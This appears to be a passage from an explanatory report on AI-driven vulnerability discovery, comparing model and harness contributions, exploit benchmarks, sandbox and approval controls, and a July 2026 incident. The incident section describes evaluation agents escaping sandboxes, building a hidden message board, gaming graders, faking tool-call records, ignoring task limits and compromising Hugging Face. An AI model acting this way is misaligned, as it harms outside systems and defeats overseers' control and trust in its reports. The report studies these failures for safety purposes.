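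A temporary block can protect users while engineers review a patch. Cloudflare now offers its harness to selected customers, and Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the harness can propose a firewall rule alongside each patch. For the upload program, the rule might reject requests with overlong file names before they reach the server. The model cannot apply either change. Software outside the model checks each proposal, Cloudflare's staff review it, and the customer decides whether to use the patch. Customers can authorise Cloudflare in advance to deploy the firewall rules, which are easier to withdraw than a change to the program.

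## Whether the model or the harness matters more in finding vulnerabilities

Cloudflare and Mozilla both ran Claude Mythos Preview in harnesses they had built themselves, so their results don't show how much the model contributed. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, describing it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical evidence.

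AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, replied within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting advantage lies in the software and expertise around the model. Each company was arguing for the importance of the part that it sells. Fort supported his claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* with tests of much cheaper models.

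### The harness behind Anthropic's results

Carlini and colleagues used a far simpler harness than Cloudflare's. It starts an isolated container holding a program and its source code, runs Claude Code inside it, and gives the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and returns either a bug report with a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing.

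For a large project, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. The harness then gives each agent a different file, starting with the highest ratings. Finally, another Mythos Preview agent judges whether the bug in each report is real and important.

About a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for vulnerabilities cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

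Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, with one run on each. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. It also took full control of the program, the most severe category, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The newer model was somewhat more than twice as good at causing crashes, which requires finding a flaw, but its advantage in exploiting flaws was much larger.

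Fort answers that the file ranking, parallel runs and final check already make up a system, and that other models can work inside a similar one.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The first is in the operating system FreeBSD and resembles the flaw in the upload program. A server copies data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. The second, the OpenBSD flaw, is much subtler. To see it, someone reading the code has to connect a missing check, a comparison that gives wrong answers for numbers very far apart, and a write to a list entry that no longer exists.

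He extracted the relevant code, added some context and sent it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. Each model received a single request and had no tools. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort then ran most of the models on both versions, generally three times each:

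| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not reported | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

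The false alarms considerably weaken the eight-out-of-eight result. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, a reviewer cannot use its report to identify the dangerous one, even if the model correctly calculates how much memory is left in the block, as GPT-OSS-20b did. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort also acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how the numbers wrap around.

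Fort instead concludes from the table that no model is best at everything. Qwen3 32B did well on the repaired FreeBSD code but classified the flawed OpenBSD code as secure. He calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" and takes it as a reason to build systems that can use several models.

### Choosing which code to examine

The main objection to AISLE's test is that Fort had already done much of the search by choosing which code to show the models. The FreeBSD kernel directory holds about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and he gave each model one function. Fort accepted that his results were an upper bound for an unaided search, but replied that a well-designed harness narrows the code in the same way before the model judges it.

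*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the narrowing helps. Five models each made eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts, but identified at least two of the flaw's three parts every time it was given only the function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together gave the right function and part of the mechanism as their main finding in 2 of 16 whole-file attempts, and in all 16 attempts with the function alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro never explained the OpenBSD flaw, even when given only the function.

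This supports both sides. Fort's first test did skip a hard part of the job, and narrowing the code also made the same models much more successful, as he says a harness can. But Semgrep knew which function to cut out. A real harness also has to present thousands of harmless functions, and the model has to flag almost none of them.

Fort met the objection more directly a week later. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines that makes no attempt to choose promising files. It sends every file through the same three steps:

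1. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters and which memory blocks have a fixed size.
2. A second request looks for flaws, using the briefing and worked examples of common memory errors.
3. Several rounds of sceptical review, with the ability to search the rest of the code, decide which findings survive.

Six models given the complete file detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs with this scanner, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. The difference seems to come from the harness, but the samples are small, and Semgrep gave full credit only when the flaw was the model's main finding.

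Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, at least one of which the maintainer has confirmed. So a weak model can find new bugs in a large codebase without anyone pointing it to the right function. But the coding assistants may have run on much stronger models, in which case the weak model did not make the final judgment.

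Price affects how a harness should search. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100, or under 0.3 cents per FreeBSD file, so there was little need to choose which files to scan. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* puts the cost of a more elaborate workflow at up to $30 per file. At that price, covering the same 35,000 files could cost about $1 million, so it is worth ranking them first. In Vidoc's workflow, Opus 4.6 reproduced both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, although it had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 reproduced only the FreeBSD flaw, so the choice of model still mattered.

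The cheap scanner's prompts concentrate on memory errors in C and C++. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, and some of the 15 were not found by any model. Fort reports no result for the harder test of his argument, the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic showcased.

### Rejecting false alarms

Three models took part in both of AISLE's FreeBSD tests: GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B. Adding up their runs gives a rough measure of what the scanner changed:

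| Set-up | Detected the flaw | Raised a false alarm on repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One request containing only the function | 9 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file in AISLE's scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

With the scanner, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more real flaws, partly because they had a whole file to search. The second test also counted only false alarms about this flaw, so a scanner can pass it and still produce many wrong findings elsewhere.

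An independent attempt to reproduce the result found that problem. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on such tools, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed every check. The researcher read all of them and judged one to be a real defect, which was not the flaw Anthropic had showcased. At the same rate, the whole kernel would yield about 21,000 findings, though the network code tested probably produces more than average.

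A single run was a poor guide to what Gemma or GPT-OSS-20b could do. Gemma had missed the showcased flaw because it hallucinated a length check, but when the researcher repeated the scan of that file 17 times, it found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b had found the flaw but failed to confirm it. When the review was repeated 14 times, the finding passed 11 times.

The researcher then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. Gemma's list fell from 30 findings to 5, and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate test, the stage kept the showcased flaw in all five trials. This is good evidence that a harness can remove false alarms without a better model. But the researcher designed the stage after reading the 30 findings, so it may work less well on new code. The researcher also doesn't report whether the stage kept the one real defect.

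For memory errors, the harness can do even better by running the code. Carlini and colleagues use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. With that check in place, Mozilla received 112 Firefox bug reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. A flaw in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, may not cause a crash that such a tool can detect. For these flaws, the harness depends much more on the model's judgment of what the program is supposed to do.

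Cloudflare designed its harness to over-report, but noticed that, compared with other models, Mythos Preview produced findings with fewer hedges and clearer steps for reproducing the flaw, so engineers needed less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss them.

### Counting discoveries

AISLE later based its argument on its record of finding vulnerabilities. On 29 April 2026, FreeBSD patched three that Joshua Rogers, a researcher at AISLE, had found with the company's system. Two were in the program that obtains a computer's network address, and one of those let an attacker on the same local network take full control of the machine. The third was in a library that programs use to exchange data. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three advisories for each company, and Anthropic's three include the showcased flaw from March.

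The findings show that AISLE could find serious flaws without Mythos, in code that Anthropic had already searched with it. They don't establish that the two systems are equally good. Neither company has published what its search cost, and both had further findings they could not yet disclose. A count of three also doesn't reflect how difficult each discovery was.

AISLE has a longer record in other projects. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* credits the company with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three OpenSSL releases. AISLE also says that, by late August, it had found six of the ten curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none. These results make it hard to argue that finding vulnerabilities depends on Mythos. But they compare whole organisations, including their security experts, and AISLE might have found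 more with a stronger model in the same system.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers it unclear how much better Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities than older models on a fixed budget. Its June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the monthly total of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's supporters can cite these increases, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

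A comparison can be unfair even when the task is fixed. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked a Mythos-based product 15th of 17 by the share of known access-control flaws it found. But that product was set up to look for many other kinds of flaw at the same time, and Semgrep scored it differently from the rest.

### Building exploits and chaining flaws

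The evidence for a large improvement in the model is much stronger for exploiting known flaws than for finding new ones. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, makes the comparison more cleanly. It uses the 41 flaws in Chrome's web-code engine on which Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1, and it supplies the patches that fixed them, so the models don't have to find the flaws. Every model runs in the same harness for up to 300 turns. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that in this harness Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21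 of the flaws and no other model did so for any. One other model did so for two flaws in a proprietary harness. A better harness can evidently help at this step, but in these tests the choice of model mattered far more. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

Results from a second benchmark, ExploitGym, support the same conclusion. With Claude Code as the harness and two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

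Fort had also asked his small models about exploitation, but had them only describe attacks. They suggested plausible methods and recognised which protections were missing. He then added that the attack code was too large for the space available. None of them proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the code across several requests. Some suggested other workarounds, which nobody tested. Fort grants that this step may need a model like Mythos, but expects that tools would narrow the gap.

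Chaining means combining several flaws that do little harm separately into one serious attack. In the Linux kernel, one flaw might reveal where data sits in memory and another might let the attacker change that data. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws into a working exploit.

Cloudflare's comparison changed the model and kept the harness. Other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they would identify an interesting flaw, explain why it mattered and then stop, leaving the chain unfinished. Cloudflare gives no counts. It had also used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which probably widened the gap. Nobody has reported whether the other models would finish more chains if the harness had a stage for this, such as an agent that receives every confirmed minor flaw and looks only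 for ways to combine them.

Epoch AI's review supports the distinction between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The benchmark scores come from several organisations that used different harnesses and budgets, so the estimate does not fully isolate the model's contribution.

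Researchers also disagree about how much this matters to defenders. Fort argues that defenders can ignore exploits, because every flaw they repair leaves an attacker one fewer part to use. That holds if they can repair everything, but Cloudflare's engineers had more than 7,000 findings to deal with, and working exploits help engineers decide which to fix first. Carlini and colleagues add that they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable if they had only read the source code, because the system normally protects against such errors. Trying to exploit the flaw showed that the protection didn't apply to that function.

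### How long a model's lead lasts

AISLE's claim about a lasting advantage is different from a claim about whether the model or the harness contributes more today. A model could account for most of a result but give its developer only a short lead if others soon release an equally good one.

AISI measures that lead by comparing open-weight models with closed ones on attack tasks. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill, and nearly 7 months behind on the longer attacks in AISI's cyber ranges. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

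The pattern fits Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which attributes the remaining gap for another open-weight model less to basic security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long tasks. A harness can supply some of that reliability by keeping records and retrying failed steps. AISI made no special effort to adapt its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

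Building exploits was again the exception. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July and placed it significantly below the latest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. Open-weight models can still build some exploits, as GLM 5.3 did from Mozilla's published fixes.

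Open-weight models have improved quickly since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with the Kimi model cost about $42.

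A lead of four to seven months supports Fort's view that a model alone is not a lasting advantage. But harnesses also spread. AISLE has released its simple scanner, and Cloudflare has published a guide to building a harness like its own. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, one researcher describes finding new flaws with his own orchestrated workflow and models including the open-weight GLM 5.1. The hardest parts of AISLE's system to copy may be its experts and its relationships with maintainers, which are neither model nor harness.

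### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these comparisons varies both the model and the harness at every step while holding spending and human help constant. A suitable experiment could use 40 vulnerabilities from ten large programs, all fixed after every model's training data cutoff. The set should include simple memory errors, subtle ones like the OpenBSD flaw, and logic errors. Each program would appear in both flawed and repaired versions, and the people preparing the harnesses would not know which flaws were in the set.

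Researchers could run four models, such as a Mythos-class model, an older closed model, a leading open-weight model and a small model. Each would run in three harnesses, such as Anthropic's simple one, AISLE's scanner and a multi-stage system like Cloudflare's. Cloudflare had tuned its harness for Mythos Preview and AISLE had written its scanner for small models, so researchers would spend the same amount of time adapting each harness to each model, using a separate set of flaws.

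Each of the 12 combinations would search every program five times with a budget of $2,000 per search. Reviewers would read only the top 30 findings from each search, without knowing which combination had produced them. The main results would be how many of the 40 flaws appeared among those findings and how many false alarms the reviewers had to read. The 600 searches would cost $1.2 million, a little over 1% of the credits that Anthropic committed to its own programme.

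Complete searches would show which combination works best but not why, so the researchers would also test each task separately:

| Task | What every model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting code | A whole program | The flawed function is among the first 1% it chooses |
| Recognising a flaw | The flawed function mixed with harmless ones | A correct explanation of the flaw |
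| Rejecting false alarms | True and false reports, with repaired code included | Keeping the true reports and dismissing the others |
| Building an exploit | One confirmed flaw and a test system | An automatic check confirms unauthorised access |
| Chaining | Several confirmed minor flaws | A working attack that needs at least two of them |

For the chaining task, experts would first need to confirm that a working combination exists.

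The last part would substitute the strongest model for the small one in one step at a time. Suppose the small model finds 10 of the 40 flaws when it does every step, and the strongest model finds 24. If using the strongest model only to select code raises the small model's total to 12, while using it only to reject false alarms raises the total to 20, most of the strongest model's advantage comes from judging reports. A company could then search with the small model and pay for the more expensive one only to judge reports.

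If AISLE is right about discovery, changing the harness should affect the number of flaws found more than changing the model does, including for subtle flaws. If instead the Mythos-class model is itself far better at discovering flaws, it should be clearly ahead in all three harnesses at the same cost.

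## How a harness limits what a model can do

The harnesses described so far mostly helped models find and exploit flaws, but a harness can also restrict a model, because the model can act only through it. The main controls are sandboxes, permission rules, human approval, automatic review by another model, and system prompts.

OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, can use all of them. According to OpenAI's documentation, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current project folder.

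OpenAI lists three common approval policies that determine when Codex has to stop and ask the user. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it does not ask. A user can combine "never" with a setting that removes the file and network boundaries, and then only the model's training and instructions restrain the agent.

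### Enforced limits and instructions

| Control | What it does | Holds if the model ignores its instructions? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Blocks access to files, networks and processes outside a boundary | Yes | The boundary has a flaw, or a permitted service leads outside it |
| Permission rule | Allows an action, blocks it or holds it for approval | Yes, for actions that pass through the harness | The rule allows something harmful |
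| Human approval | Lets a person decide on one action | Yes, for actions that pass through the harness | The person misjudges the request or approves out of habit |
| Automatic review | Lets another model decide on one action | Yes, for actions that pass through the harness | The reviewing model misjudges the request |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | No | The model's output does not comply |

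A careful designer uses instructions as well as enforced limits. A network rule covers only the addresses somebody listed, while an instruction such as "don't affect real users" also applies to cases nobody foresaw.

Human approval takes time. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls during a review and one in 20 needs approval, a person has to make 50 decisions and may start approving requests without reading them. Codex can send these requests to a second agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second agent sees a shortened transcript and the exact action, and decides only whether that action should run. OpenAI designed it to block actions such as searching for credentials, sending secrets to untrusted destinations and causing irreversible damage.

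OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval, and that the automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. These figures are roughly consistent, since the reviewer would reject about two of every 200 requests, and Codex often finds a safer way to continue after a rejection, which might leave one for a person to decide.

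Neither figure measures safety, because neither shows how many of the approved requests were harmful. OpenAI says the reviewer did well in tests with dangerous actions. But the reviewer is also a model and may share the agent's blind spots, as reviewers in earlier studies did. It also doesn't examine actions that the sandbox and the permission rules already allow.

### How permissions and sandboxes fail separately

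Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxing and permissions as separate components because either can fail while the other works.

Suppose the agent is allowed to change anything in the upload program's folder but can't access the rest of the computer or the internet. While tidying up after a test, it deletes the only copy of some sample files. The sandbox worked, since nothing outside the folder changed, but the permission rule failed because it allowed deletion without approval. Automatic review would not have helped, since the deletion was within the allowed limits.

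Suppose a person must approve every command that contacts another machine. A program that the agent runs exploits a flaw in the sandbox and takes control of the host computer. The program can then open connections without a tool call, so the harness has nothing to hold for approval. Any approval requests that still appear are unreliable, because the program may be able to change which command runs after the person approves it.

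### OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations left their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had also attempted. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
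|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using such notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes |
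| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the intrusion and announces this |

OpenAI therefore had several warnings before the intrusion, but the leaders in charge of responding to the outage in July did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

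Hugging Face at first didn't know who was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an agent framework that appeared to use "an agentic security-research harness" and adds that the model was still unknown. The description of the harness was close, since the agents were taking a security test. But the company wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face also couldn't tell from the type of harness who was running the agents, or that nobody had ordered the attack.

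Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

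### Missing safeguards and a shared service

The evaluation was meant to measure the models' maximum ability, so OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI used monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the monitors on these evaluations. The need to measure maximum ability was no reason to leave them out, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score.

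Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted to supply software packages. Many agents used the same login, and Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could notice one another there and leave text for others to find.

In May, agents built the first message board inside an intact sandbox because their permissions were too broad. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used the login they had been given and did not exploit any flaw. The login was meant for installing packages, but it also let them write. By July, agents had broken out of the sandbox. A rule requiring approval for certain tool calls could then have done little about programs already running elsewhere.

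### Tasks that may have been impossible

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this difference is expected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that the unsolved tasks were a significant reason agents began probing their sandboxes.

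Nobody knows exactly how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30% to 40%, or about 270 to 360 tasks. That is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Both numbers could be right if models received credit for some tasks without using the specified flaw. This is plausible because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only whether an agent had retrieved the right string, known as the flag.

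Most of the agents' effort was pointless because the grader checked only the flag. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, which would have earned a perfect score if submitted. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended method. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

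The task instructions told every agent to use only the specified flaw, but nothing enforced this limit. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged the limit and noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. After doing so, one agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Persistence as a risk

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. It had also trained the internal research model to be persistent, and the agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning an agent used, the more likely it was to join the message board.

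The arithmetic of retries applies to unwanted actions too. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking an important limit. Over 100 actions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 1%. Over 10,000 actions, it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

This probably understates the risk for a long run, because it assumes the chance stays the same. In OpenAI's evaluations, agents turned to more extreme methods as their runs went on.

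OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, milder version of the problem, which arose during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not captured, so the company paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring it. A permission rule usually judges one action at a time, so it can miss a run that goes wrong through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

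A harness can also limit persistence by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. In ExploitGym, an agent with a broken task could only keep trying or fail. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. A harness could support this with a tool for reporting broken tasks, as long as using it does not count as a failure.

### Unplanned communication between agents

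In the CSI study, software had to remind agents to use a shared blackboard, and one harness never used it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, built a shared blackboard without being asked. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI trained some models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit of collaborating carried over when that tool was switched off. During training, an agent would sometimes leave a note in a shared system as a memory aid, and another agent would find it and reply.

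The message board weakened limits that OpenAI had set for each agent separately. An agent normally stops working when its budget runs out. But one agent that was running low sent its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that could be traced to this coordinator. Agents also pooled information that none of them could have gathered alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

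The agents developed their own permission system, with messages such as HOLD, VETO and GO, and it sometimes restrained them. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But the system had no real authority. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

OpenAI describes an agent that had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as authorisation. The message worked much like a prompt injection. In a sound harness, approval has to come through a channel that other agents cannot write to.

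None of the agents tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. In their reasoning, some agents cited the lack of an obvious way to report the problem as a reason for not doing so, which is another argument for building a reporting tool into the harness.

### Where the independent investigation agrees and differs

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free model access. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

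The two accounts agree on the main points. The internal research model did most of the work in the attack, agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and the message board made an attack on this scale possible. Both found that the agents mostly tried to deceive automated graders and security checks, with little sign that they tried to deceive people.

OpenAI's summary and Wijk and colleagues differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The summary calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, although it also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the grader. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had a model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified the main motive as getting information about the grader or access to it for about 60%, and as finding solutions or other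 agents' transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully and think the motives often overlapped, so the exact split is uncertain. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' main motive.

The two accounts disagree more sharply about the agents' records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. Some agents had broken out of their containers and changed the software that carries out tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts.

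Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report says so. If the records were the same, a person or a model reviewing tool calls could have approved a harmless command that never ran. Happe and Cito's precaution of keeping the harness and its logs on a separate computer would make such tampering harder.

The accounts also give different impressions of how restrained the agents were. OpenAI gives several examples of agents that refused to take part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found refusals, but report that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined. Ethical objections in the agents' reasoning rarely changed what they did.

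Although the scale of the attack was unusual, the behaviour that led to it was not. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, and the independent investigation did not cover whether it belonged to a wider pattern. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. OpenAI's own review also found that probing of off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

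### The 100-fold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of these attempts by more than 100-fold, compared with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models.

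This is encouraging evidence that the same model can behave very differently in a different set-up. But the harness and the prompt changed together, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. Separating them would take four tests. Here is one invented set of results, giving the share of runs in which the agent attacks an outside system:

| | Generic prompt | Production prompt |
|---|---|---|
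| Research harness | 20% | 0.3% |
| Production harness | 15% | 0.19% |

In this example, the two changes together reduce the rate by a factor of about 105, but the prompt alone reduces it by a factor of 67. Most of the protection would then come from text that the model can ignore, and a long run or a persuasive message from another agent might weaken that protection. If the harness alone produced most of the reduction, it might be enforcing a limit, which would be more dependable.

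The result comes from a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general safety multiplier. OpenAI says the propensity "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case instead of the average. It gives no baseline rate or number of runs, and it calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. OpenAI had stopped running the internal research model by 25 July, so the test may not have included the model that drove the attack. The independent investigation did not examine how well safeguards work, so it neither supports nor contradicts the figure.

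Even a true 100-fold reduction might not be enough at this scale. If the rate fell from 20% to 0.2%, about 20 of 10,000 agents would still attack an outside system. If they could communicate, one agent's success might give the others access.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is useful evidence about the reviewer's judgment, but in normal use the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the agent's existing limits. It might never have examined the first notes on the shared service, because the agents' login allowed them.

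### Controls added after the incident

OpenAI has since added limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Riskier agents must run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had used it. These layers help most if one flaw can't defeat several of them.

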